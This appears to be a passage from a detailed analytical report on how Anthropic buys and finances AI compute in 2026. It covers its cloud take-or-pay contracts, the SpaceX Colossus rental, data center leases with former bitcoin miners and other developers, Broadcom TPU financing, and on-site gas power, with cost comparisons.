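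Riot plans to fund the other $4 million per megawatt at Corsicana through a project loan. If Riot cannot arrange one, the tenant must provide the money and deduct it from later rent. Anthropic, if it is the tenant, could have to provide $3.6 billion during construction. At Hawesville, TeraWulf is responsible for raising the money for the buildings.

Hut 8 has found borrowing easier. Besides the River Bend notes, it sold $4.25 billion of notes for the first half of Beacon Point at 6.129 percent. If TeraWulf could borrow $5 billion for Hawesville at that rate instead of 7.5 percent, it would save about $69 million a year. But Beacon Point's tenant is itself an investment-grade company, while TeraWulf depends on Google's guarantee.

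The Beacon Point lenders have a claim on the project but not on Hut 8 itself. This kind of borrowing lets a small company build several campuses without one failure bringing down the rest. It is less reassuring for a tenant waiting for its building, because the parent company may lack the money to rescue a project that runs over budget, and may not be obliged to.

The miners' schedules also overlap. River Bend, Hawesville, Rockdale and Corsicana, which total about 1,750 MW, should all open between the second quarter of 2027 and July 2028. They need the same kinds of electricians, transformers and switchgear, so a shortage could delay several of them at once, even though Anthropic has spread its risk across landlords.

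The cost of a delay to Anthropic would depend on the site. At Hawesville, rent on each hall starts only after the hall passes its tests. At Corsicana, rent on each phase starts no later than 60 days after Riot hands over a site with power, and the tenant pays for the full capacity whether or not it uses it. That rent is about $55 million a month for the first 400 MW. If the tenant's own contractors are late, it will pay that rent before it can use the data center.

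## What does Anthropic buy from cloud providers and other chip owners?

Among the miners' converted campuses, only the finished part of Lake Mariner will have room for Anthropic's work before 2027. Until then, Anthropic depends on companies that already have chips running. Its largest long-term cloud contracts are with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. When it needed a lot of capacity at once, it turned to SpaceX, which owns the rival AI developer xAI.

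### What do the three big cloud contracts require?

Anthropic's take-or-pay commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total at least $276.2 billion, based on the minimums in the amended S-1 it filed on 2 November. The announcement dates below come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the yearly averages come from Sean.

| Supplier | First announcement | Minimum in the amended S-1 | Period | Average per year |
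|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2026, no dollar figure | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | April 2026, more than $100 billion over ten years | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | November 2025, $30 billion | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

The Google and Amazon contracts contain a true-up, a clause that makes Anthropic pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If Anthropic spent only $100 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $10 billion, subject to some adjustments. Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

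Anthropic can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft does not deliver the capacity. That may matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPUs it rents from other companies were arriving late. Canceling would save Anthropic money, but it would still have to find the chips somewhere else.

Amazon's minimum is close to the figure in its original announcement. Microsoft's is 50% higher than the figure in its own, and most of that increase is recent. In late September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story about a confidential draft of the S-1, gave the Microsoft minimum as $31.4 billion. Google's minimum rose from $111.1 billion in that draft to $114.5 billion on 26 October and $121.3 billion a week later. Anthropic was evidently ordering more capacity while it prepared to sell shares.

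Zinner also mentions an earlier press report of a five-year, $200 billion contract with Google, which may or may not cover the same agreements. The $200 billion may have included some of the extra TPU capacity that Anthropic has agreed to buy from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for all of the extra capacity. It leaves this sum out of its table of obligations because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic deploys it.

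### How much capacity do the minimums buy?

Anthropic's funding statement, published by its investor GIC, lists up to 5 GW of new capacity from Amazon and 5 GW of next-generation TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom. InterCapital puts the TPU agreement at about 3.5 GW, with delivery between 2027 and 2031. Anthropic will lease some of those TPUs from Broadcom rather than use them through Google's cloud.

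The minimums pay for much less than that. Epoch AI's cost model, which leaves out the provider's profit, estimates $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, Amazon's minimum of $11 billion a year would cover about 1.3 GW, roughly a quarter of the 5 GW. Amazon's costs may be lower than the model assumes because it designs its own Trainium chips, but even at half that cost the minimum would cover only about 2.6 GW.

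The 5 GW is therefore a ceiling, and Anthropic would have to pay far more than $110 billion to use all of it for most of the ten years. By the same calculation, Google's minimum would pay for at most about 1.9 GW on average, and Microsoft's about 0.8 GW. Microsoft's figure is probably lower, because its contract began as a pact that included Nvidia, whose chips are expensive. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* describes that pact. 22V Research puts the cost of renting Nvidia's newest chips at $16 million per megawatt a year, and at that rate $6.7 billion would buy about 420 MW.

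### Why did Anthropic rent from SpaceX?

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called Anthropic "evil" that month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). On 6 May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic every chip in its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee.

Anthropic had run short of compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for 10-fold. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the unexpected growth to Claude Code and Cowork, which use Claude as an agent for programming and office work. Anthropic had limited how much its customers could use Claude in response. On the day of the SpaceX deal, it lifted the five-hour caps for most paying subscribers,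 as Axios reported in *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

Few other companies could have helped so quickly. Colossus 1 had more than 300 MW of capacity and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Anthropic expected to have access to all of it within a month. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives two years as the usual time to bring a new 100 MW data center into service. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google were only weeks old, and much of the capacity they covered did not exist yet.

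SpaceX agreed partly because it was moving its training work to a newer site, Colossus II, and wanted to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Its AI business had an operating loss of $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's fee is $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, for chips SpaceX had already bought.

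Colossus 1 is also better suited to serving Anthropic's current users than to training its next model. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists Nvidia H100, H200 and newer GB200 accelerators at the site. A large training run works best on thousands of identical chips, but separate groups of chips can answer users' prompts independently. Anthropic planned to use the site mainly to answer its subscribers' prompts.

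### How did the SpaceX deal grow?

The deal soon expanded to Colossus II, and by October its possible value was well over double the first published figure. The later terms come from *Anthropic and SpaceX*, in which Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings.

| Date in 2026 | Capacity | Monthly fee | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | All of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 GPUs | Not announced | Not announced |
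| 12 June | Parts of both sites, with about 325,000 GPUs | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion through May 2029 |
| Late September | Nvidia chips, number not given | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 |
| 26 October | Nvidia chips, number not given | About $3.1 billion from December | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |

At the June price per GPU, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs. If each used as much power as the average GPU at Colossus 1, they would need about 1.1 GW. In June, the two sites together provided about 1.0 GW. SpaceX needed some of that to train Grok 5 at Colossus II, according to a passage from its prospectus quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). SpaceX must have added a lot of capacity since then or raised its price, and it may well have done both.

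### Can either company walk away?

Under the June terms, either company could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so SpaceX could have taken its chips back by early November. The October terms are safer for Anthropic. They cover two agreements, and neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. With 90 days' notice after that, the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May.

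Anthropic is therefore bound to pay only 10 to 15 percent of the possible $120.5 billion. From December until those earliest exits, it would owe between $12 billion and $19 billion, depending on how the two agreements split the monthly fee.

SpaceX proposed the short notice period. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk wrote that he "thought we might need the compute back at some point" and that any renewal could be at a higher or lower price. SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity, and that its business therefore did not substantially depend on Anthropic.

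That argument was more convincing in June than it is now. In the third quarter, $5.03 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue came from a customer it calls "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, about half of SpaceX's revenue if the rest of its business stayed the same size. SpaceX would be reluctant to give that up unless it had another buyer ready or badly needed the chips for Grok.

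SpaceX seems more likely to demand a higher price than to end the deal suddenly. If chips are still scarce in the spring, it can threaten to give notice, and Anthropic would have few alternatives because Hawesville will not open until late 2027 and River Bend's first hall is not due until the second quarter. If chips become plentiful, Anthropic can make the same threat and ask for a discount.

### What does speed cost?

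In June, Anthropic's fee of $1.25 billion a month paid for Colossus 1's 300 MW and about 105,000 GPUs at Colossus II. If those GPUs use as much power each as the ones at Colossus 1, Anthropic was renting about 440 MW for roughly $34 million per megawatt a year, compared with an average rent of $2.4 million at Hawesville. Newer chips usually draw more power each, so the true price is probably a little lower than $34 million.

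The Hawesville rent also covers only the building and its power and cooling equipment, while SpaceX's price includes chips, electricity and operation.

| What the price covers | Yearly cost per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Hawesville, average rent only | $2.4 million |
| Hawesville with electricity and $10 billion of computing equipment | About $8 million |
| Hawesville with electricity and $20 billion of computing equipment | About $13 million |
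| Recent rentals of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips | About $16 million |
| SpaceX under the June terms, both sites | About $34 million |

SpaceX's price is therefore about three to four times the full cost of Hawesville, rather than 20 times. This comparison still favors SpaceX, because many of the GPUs at Colossus 1 are several years old and do less work per unit of electricity than the chips Anthropic will install in 2027. On the other hand, the Hawesville estimates leave out repairs, staff and interest on the equipment.

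The contracts also carry different risks, because Anthropic can leave SpaceX after a few months but has signed a 20-year lease in Hawesville, Kentucky. But six months of SpaceX's service at the full rate costs $18.6 billion, about as much as all 20 years of rent at Hawesville, so renting from SpaceX only makes sense as a temporary measure.

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic named this spending and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations as main causes of that quarter's loss. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but the $5.0 billion almost exactly matches what SpaceX received from Customer B.

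Total compute and infrastructure costs rose 77 percent from the previous quarter, to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47 percent. These costs equaled 58 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent, according to *Anthropic, Amended*, by Cape Fear Advisors (2026).

SpaceX's price is about twice that of the Vera Rubin rentals. If Anthropic's short-term compute cost twice as much as the same capacity under a long contract, a long contract would have saved it $2.5 billion and turned its $567 million operating loss into a profit of about $1.9 billion. If all its compute also earned the same revenue per unit of capacity, each dollar spent on short-term compute brought in about $1.15 of revenue, compared with $2.30 for each dollar spent on long-term compute.

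That is a thin margin from which to pay salaries and other costs. The actual return was probably better, because Anthropic meant to use SpaceX's chips mainly to serve paying customers, while some of its other compute goes to research and training. The cheaper long-term capacity also wasn't available in May, so the alternative was to keep limiting customers' usage and lose some of them to competitors.

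### Which other companies sell Anthropic compute?

Anthropic has also signed deals with several smaller providers, but some of them still need to secure financing or data centers. It has committed about $35 billion to Lambda, which is to supply computing from Hut 8's Beacon Point campus. Nearly all of that commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its data center.

In October, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, a newsletter post on the draft S-1, that Lambda and Nscale together could receive up to $86 billion. That would put Nscale's share at around $51 billion. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. The yearly value of its Anthropic contract is about 23 times its current revenue, so it would have to expand greatly to deliver.

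Akamai, best known for speeding up websites, is a safer supplier. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it over seven years, according to *Adding it Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). That is $1.66 billion a year, equal to 39 percent of Akamai's revenue, which is a large contract but one an established company can plausibly handle. The cloud provider CoreWeave has also announced Anthropic as a customer, but neither company's regulatory filings give the size of that deal.

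The chip company AMD plans to supply capacity worth more than $20 billion and to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. The two companies still have to settle some pricing, financing and capacity terms. AMD's investment would in effect return up to a quarter of the first $20 billion that Anthropic spends.

In late October, Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue, and predicted that many small cloud providers would fail or merge. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with them for Anthropic's business. But Anthropic also warns investors that if its suppliers cannot borrow, they may deliver late, raise their prices or not deliver at all. In that case, Anthropic would have to keep paying SpaceX for longer.

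### How does Anthropic use four kinds of chips?

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It has built software, which it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", that assigns work to specific chips and clouds. Forlini reports that the software took years of investment.

Engineers have to adapt a model when they move it between chip families, because the families differ in how much memory each chip has, how fast the chips exchange data and which number formats they handle well. They have to divide the model among the chips differently on each system and rewrite the small programs that do most of the arithmetic. They also have to check that the model's answers are still as good, because small rounding differences can add up over a long response.

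Anthropic has to repeat at least some of this work for every new model and every new generation of chips. In return, it can buy whatever computing capacity is available. When it ran short in the spring, it could use SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs within weeks because its software already supported them. A company that used only TPUs would have had to spend months preparing or wait for more capacity from Google.

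The orchestration software is most useful for answering prompts, because each prompt is a separate job that can go to any suitable cluster with room. A training run is much harder to move because its chips constantly exchange results, so it normally stays on one kind of chip. Amazon is still Anthropic's main training partner, so a problem with Trainium could be more serious than a problem with any one cluster that serves users.

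Using several chip families also gives Anthropic some leverage over prices, but that leverage is limited. Only Amazon supplies Trainium, and Google controls the TPU design even when Broadcom leases out the chips. Anthropic can choose between several suppliers of Nvidia GPUs, including Microsoft, SpaceX and Lambda, but they all have to buy from Nvidia. And if every cluster is full, the software can't move work to another one.

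### What if a supplier is also a rival?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and offer them to their cloud customers. They also develop competing AI. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if they reduced its compute, raised the price or ended the contracts.

Two of the cloud providers, Google and Amazon, are helping Anthropic pay for the compute they sell it. Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more through 2030. Amazon bought $5.0 billion under its April agreement and may add up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones.

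Google can delay some of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which is when Anthropic would need it most. Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the conditions are because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and Amazon's capacity milestones in the published contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, by Rijo (2026).

Even if Google and Amazon provided the whole $50 billion, it would cover only 22 percent of Anthropic's minimum payments to them. Most of the money has to come from customers and other investors.

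The shareholdings probably protect Anthropic more than they threaten it. Amazon valued its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum Anthropic will pay it over ten years. If Amazon damaged Anthropic enough to lower that value by a tenth, it would lose about $24 billion, or more than two years of those payments.

The investors also have limited formal power. Amazon can own at most 12 percent of Anthropic and Google 14.99 percent, although each can waive its own cap. Anthropic gives its strategic partners mainly Class N shares, which normally carry no votes.

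A supplier could still harm Anthropic unintentionally. When chips are scarce, Google has to choose among its Gemini models, its other cloud customers and Anthropic. A delay of a few months would barely affect the value of Google's stake, but it could force Anthropic to limit its customers again or buy more short-term compute. A delay at Microsoft would have a similar effect. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so it has less money at stake than Google.

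Anthropic plans to replace its expensive short-term compute with chips it leases itself through Anthropic Direct. This should make it less dependent on the big cloud providers. Google will be harder to replace than the others because it designs the TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom, and it guarantees the rent on the Kentucky data center.

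## What is Anthropic building through campus developers?

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's partners secure the land and power, provide the buildings and then manage the sites, as Forlini explains. Anthropic commits to the space and the chips separately.

Anthropic commits to the buildings before the chips because buildings take longer to arrange but make up less of the total cost, according to the S-1 as quoted in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026). This lets Anthropic put off the larger spending "until our specific compute needs are more certain."

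Anthropic may not wait long after signing a lease to order chips. It procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub. Hut 8 allowed 16 to 18 months between announcing the River Bend lease and delivering the first hall, so Anthropic would have to order chips for a site like that within about six months of the lease. At Hawesville, where the first hall should open in late 2027, it would need to order the first chips around the end of 2026.

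The larger benefit is that Anthropic can change its plans later. With five-year chip leases, it could choose new hardware three times during the 20-year Hawesville lease. If demand fell short, it could leave halls empty. It would still owe an average of $950 million a year in rent for the whole campus, but it would avoid roughly $2 billion a year in equipment costs.

### Is Hawesville part of Anthropic Direct?

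The Hawesville lease is probably part of a plan by Anthropic to lease and manage its own data centers. Anthropic leases the whole campus, will supply the computing equipment and signed for the building well before it needed the chips. The timing also fits. On 11 June, a Reuters story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd cited a report that Anthropic had such a plan and wanted Google to guarantee the rent. Anthropic had already signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for over 1 GW in total. TeraWulf announced the Hawesville lease 25 days after the Reuters story, and Google's guarantee followed in November.

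Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its first Direct facility had already opened, so it must have signed for that one much earlier. Forlini dates the program's first contracts to around 30 September, but that date is the end of a reporting period and doesn't rule out a lease from July.

Who will run the computers is unsettled. Anthropic describes Direct as facilities that partners operate for it, but TeraWulf has agreed to run only the power and cooling. Anthropic could hire Fluidstack or another operator to run the computers, or employ the staff itself.

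Anthropic was already working this way at River Bend, where it supplies Google TPUs, Parekh reports, although Fluidstack is the tenant. The Hawesville arrangement is more direct because Anthropic leases the site itself.

### What happened to the $50 billion plan?

In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in data centers with Fluidstack. The data centers would be in Texas and New York, with more sites to follow, and would open "throughout 2026." Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the project as Anthropic's first major build-out outside its cloud partners.

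Anthropic did not name the sites. Epoch AI has since identified five, with 1,428 MW of critical IT load and about $15.2 billion of construction debt.

| Campus | Developer | Critical IT load | Project debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
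| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc, Indiana | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

Neither Texas landlord has named Anthropic as the user. But the first three campuses are in states named in Anthropic's announcement, and Fluidstack had signed up for all three in the months before the announcement, so Epoch AI is probably right to include them.

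The debt for the buildings and the $34.5 billion that investors committed for TPUs total almost exactly $50 billion. Very little of that is Anthropic's own money. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about 1 percent of the total. The plan that Anthropic called an investment consists mostly of promises to pay rent, which other companies have borrowed against.

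Anthropic has not publicly named the Direct facility that opened in 2026. It is most likely Lake Mariner, which is partly running and had the earliest opening date of the campuses known to be for Anthropic. It could also be Barber Lake, if Anthropic is the user there. The three Texas and New York campuses total 753 MW, so only about half of the five-site capacity would have been ready in 2026 even if they had all opened on time. River Bend should start opening in the second quarter of 2027.

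Meridian Arc is the largest of the five and the only one without a bitcoin miner behind it. The developer Potentia had proposed a 2.1 GW project in Sullivan County, Indiana. Fluidstack and a partner are now building the first part, two data centers on about 140 acres with their own substation, according to New Project Media's *Data center start-up Potentia behind 2.1 GW Indiana project*. The partner is related to Coatue, an investment firm that owns shares in Anthropic. Google backs the lease.

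Cahill (2026) reports that the project's five-year notes pay 6.25 percent. That is 1.5 percentage points less than TeraWulf pays on its Lake Mariner bonds, which Google also supports. Lenders seem to have become more comfortable with this kind of project between October 2025 and April 2026, and they also lent much more per megawatt.

Fluidstack has grown very quickly to take on this work. It raised $830 million in July at a valuation of $7.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Fluidstack raises $830M at $7.5B valuation* (2026). Its rent at Lake Mariner and River Bend alone will average about $1.1 billion a year, which it can pay only if Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Anthropic, in turn, relies on a young company to run computers at several campuses.

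### Which other developers are building for Anthropic?

Anthropic's list of developers grew quickly in 2026, though some of the projects are still at an early stage.

| Developer and location | Reported size | Power | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus Data Centers, Hubbard, Texas | 1.6 GW | On-site gas plant | First phase financed by August |
| Theseus Infrastructure, United States | Not announced | Not announced | Company announced in August |
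| Volta, Norway | Not announced | Hydropower | Seeking about $5 billion of debt in August |
| EverWind, Point Tupper, Nova Scotia | Not announced | Renewable projects across the province | $10 billion plan announced in October |
| Stream Data Centers, United States | Up to 1 GW | Not announced | In talks in October |

Dina (2026) reports in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* that Anthropic will be the main tenant of the Nexus campus, a 2,900-acre site about 70 miles south of Dallas. The financing totals roughly $16 billion. Google guarantees the senior debt, and lenders led by Eagle Point provided $1.3 billion of riskier debt that ranks behind it.

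The project has grown since March, when the Financial Times reported 612 MW for $5 billion. Forkast later reported 1.6 GW for $15 billion. At Hawesville's construction costs, 1.6 GW of critical IT load would cost $16 billion to $19 billion, excluding any power plant. The 1.6 GW is therefore probably gross power, or it includes later phases that the current financing does not cover.

Macquarie's funds and GIC jointly own Theseus and will supply most of the equity for each project. The data centers will be for Anthropic alone. This arrangement differs less from the $50 billion plan than The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* suggests. The article contrasts paying rent now with investing under that plan, but other companies are paying for most of the Fluidstack sites too. Theseus adds a large pool of equity that could go into many campuses, which a small miner can't offer.

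Stanciuc (2026) reports in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* that Volta is leasing its Norwegian campus from a bitcoin miner. As of November, Norway and Canada were the only countries where Anthropic had publicly committed to renewable power, according to *How AI is powered* (2026), the Better Data Center Project's study of Anthropic's electricity use and emissions.

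Stream's sites are more like Hawesville. Parekh reports that Stream bought two failed hydrogen projects from Plug Power. Making hydrogen from water takes a lot of electricity, as smelting aluminum does, so these sites may also have valuable grid connections. Anthropic seems to care more about when a site can get power than about how it was used before.

### How does Broadcom supply and finance the chips?

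Anthropic's payments under Direct's five-year leases come to $125.2 billion, excluding interest, according to Forlini. Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce TPUs, is the main supplier. AI XPV Platform, which buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, can borrow $34.5 billion for just over 1 GW. At that price, $125.2 billion would pay for about 3.6 GW. This is close to the 3.5 GW that InterCapital reported for the TPU agreement, so most of the money is probably for those TPUs.

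Lenders to AI XPV Platform release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom then has to cover what the senior lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

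Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion directly. According to Rijo's account of the contract, an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee for its chips. Anthropic can pay the fee with a note, a written promise to repay the amount later, so Broadcom makes the loan without handing over any cash.

The notes carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion if Anthropic left it unpaid for five years. The rate is 13 percent for notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and a $1 billion note at that rate would grow to $1.9 billion over the same five years.

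That is expensive compared with AI XPV Platform, where even the riskiest lenders accepted 8.5 percent. Anthropic would presumably use the notes when it needed to save cash while its revenue caught up with its orders. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose as much as $71 billion, assuming the notes and the backstop cover different chips, but it evidently considers the sales worth that risk.

The TPU financing is another sign that TeraWulf's $10 billion estimate for Hawesville's equipment is low. At up to $34.5 million per megawatt, equipment for 401 MW would cost as much as $13.8 billion.

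### What do the dedicated power contracts require?

Besides the uncapped fuel costs, some of Anthropic's 20-year power and data center contracts include take-or-pay compute payments and charges that rise every year. Global Data Center Hub argues that developers could not finance the power without such terms. A lender can resell chips if a tenant defaults, but a gas plant that serves a single campus has no other customer.

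That is mostly true of a plant without a grid connection. Someone could move the smaller generators to another site, and a plant near a transmission line might eventually sell its power to the grid. Both would take time, and lenders would rather have Anthropic's promise.

The Better Data Center Project estimates that about 2.5 GW of Anthropic's site-specific capacity, or roughly a quarter of the total, will use on-site gas. Four-fifths of that gas capacity is engines and simple-cycle turbines, which let their hot exhaust escape. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make more electricity, so it burns less gas for the same output, but it takes longer to build.

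Anthropic is buying some equipment itself. Hong reports that it took over orders for 1.7 GW of generators that the supplier OnePWR Solutions had placed with Caterpillar, in a deal worth $3.4 billion. The generators should become available within two years. The price is about seven times what Anthropic spent on all property and equipment in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic is evidently now willing to use its own money to avoid a wait for power.

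At $2 million per megawatt, generators for Hawesville's full 482 MW would cost about $960 million. TeraWulf paid about $302 million for the whole site, including its grid connection. A campus without a grid connection would also need spare generators, because some are always out of service for repairs.

Fuel is the part of the cost with no fixed limit. Engines and simple-cycle turbines typically burn about 9 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour. For a campus that uses as much electricity as Hawesville, each $1 increase in the gas price per MMBtu would add about $38 million a year. A $6 increase would add about $230 million, or 7 percent of Hawesville's estimated yearly cost.

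Anthropic can probably afford expensive gas. Parekh cites an estimate that the most advanced AI companies could pay $12,791 per megawatt-hour for the electricity used to answer prompts and still earn a return. The typical wholesale price is about $50. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, expensive gas is much better for Anthropic than an idle data center.

A shortage of gas would be more serious. Anthropic warns that in places that allow on-site generation, data centers will compete for the same gas and pipeline capacity. During a severe freeze, wells and pipelines can fail just as demand for heat rises. A campus that relies only on on-site gas generation would then have to shut down, whereas Hawesville can draw on power plants across a large region. Hawesville is also exposed to gas prices, because gas plants often set the market price of electricity, but TeraWulf can ask for fixed-price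 contracts.

Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of payments under the power contract of an American colocation provider, a company that rents out space in its data centers. If the provider stopped paying for electricity, Anthropic could owe the money even if it was paying its own bills on time. $500 million would buy a little over two years of electricity for a campus the size of Hawesville.

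In February, Anthropic promised to bring new power generation online to match its data centers' demand, according to The Next Web. On-site gas helps it keep that promise. At Hawesville, however, TeraWulf buys existing power from the market, so Anthropic would have to add generation elsewhere to match that site's demand.

But new gas plants also pollute, some of them close to people's homes. Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic's electricity use will cause 17 million to 38 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million. It assumes that fossil fuel plants will meet nearly all the new demand on the grid, which is reasonable for the next few years but will become less so as utilities add wind and solar.

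### Will Anthropic Direct save money?

Anthropic expects "long-term economic advantages" from Direct. River Bend is a good test because there is an estimate of what its capacity would cost from a cloud provider. Parekh, citing Christian Okoye of the research firm Occam Edge, puts the cost of 245 MW at about $200 million a month, or $2.4 billion a year.

The cost of Direct depends mostly on the price of the chips. The table uses TeraWulf's equipment estimate for Hawesville as the low price and the TPU financing as the high one. It assumes Anthropic pays off the chips in five years at 6.2 percent interest.

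| Yearly cost at River Bend | Chips at $25 million per MW | Chips at $34.5 million per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Average building rent | $0.47 billion | $0.47 billion |
| Electricity | $0.15 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Chips | $1.46 billion | $2.02 billion |
| Total | About $2.1 billion | About $2.6 billion |

Direct would therefore cost between 13 percent less and 10 percent more than the cloud, not counting repairs and Fluidstack's fee. If Okoye's cloud price leaves out the building and electricity, it should be compared with the cost of Direct's chips alone, which would be 16 to 39 percent lower.

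Anthropic could save money in the long run by using the chips beyond the first five years. If it could keep them for two more years at little cost, it would pay only about $620 million a year for rent and electricity during that time. Its average annual cost over seven years would then fall to about $2.1 billion, even with the more expensive chips. That depends on who owns the racks when the lease ends and whether seven-year-old chips are still worth running.

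The saving is much clearer against short-term compute. Direct capacity would cost about $8.5 million to $11 million per megawatt a year at River Bend, compared with roughly $34 million under SpaceX's June terms. At first, most of the benefit will probably come from replacing short-term capacity, as Anthropic plans to do.

Opening early matters even more than the price. If River Bend opened one month sooner and Anthropic used all of it to answer customers' prompts, Anthropic could earn an extra $1.3 billion or more, according to estimates Parekh takes from The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*. That is about $6.50 for each dollar of compute at cloud prices, compared with a little over $2 for Anthropic as a whole in the second quarter.

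The two figures can be reconciled because Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training this year as on answering prompts. If a third of its compute spending earns $6.50 per dollar and the rest earns nothing directly, the average is about $2.20 per dollar. The $1.3 billion is therefore plausible for a month when customers want more than Anthropic can supply, but not as a forecast for every month of a 15-year lease.

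### What risks does Anthropic take on in return?

Under a cloud contract, the provider has to make sure the building and the chips are ready at the same time. With Direct, that becomes Anthropic's responsibility. If the chips for River Bend arrived on time and the building was three months late, Anthropic could owe $365 million to $505 million for equipment it had nowhere to use. That would cancel out more than a year of savings, even with the cheaper chips. Anthropic can limit the loss by ordering in stages or sending the racks to another site, which is easier with several similar campuses.

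Anthropic also has to deal with more companies when something breaks. A training run might fail because of the landlord's cooling, the operator's network or the manufacturer's chips, and each company has a reason to blame the others. If Anthropic rented from a cloud provider, the provider would have to sort that out itself.

Direct reduces Anthropic's dependence on Google much less than its dependence on Amazon and Microsoft. Google backs the rent or debt at Hawesville, the Fluidstack campuses and Nexus. Forkast reports that at Nexus, Google also backs the power contract and expects to receive a 20 percent stake in the data center and power plant. If it does, Anthropic would be paying rent to a company partly owned by one of its main competitors.

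Anthropic could loosen that connection by putting Nvidia or AMD chips in some of the buildings. It would then have a real choice each time a five-year chip lease ended. Until it brings in other chips, Direct mainly changes what Anthropic buys from Google.

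## How much compute does Anthropic need?

Anthropic ran on roughly 2.6 to 2.9 GW of compute in the third quarter of 2026 and will probably have around 8 GW by the end of 2027. Hawesville will add 0.4 GW, most of it in 2028.

### How short of compute is Anthropic?

Anthropic says in its S-1 that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Global Data Center Hub. It also admits it has underestimated its needs in the past.

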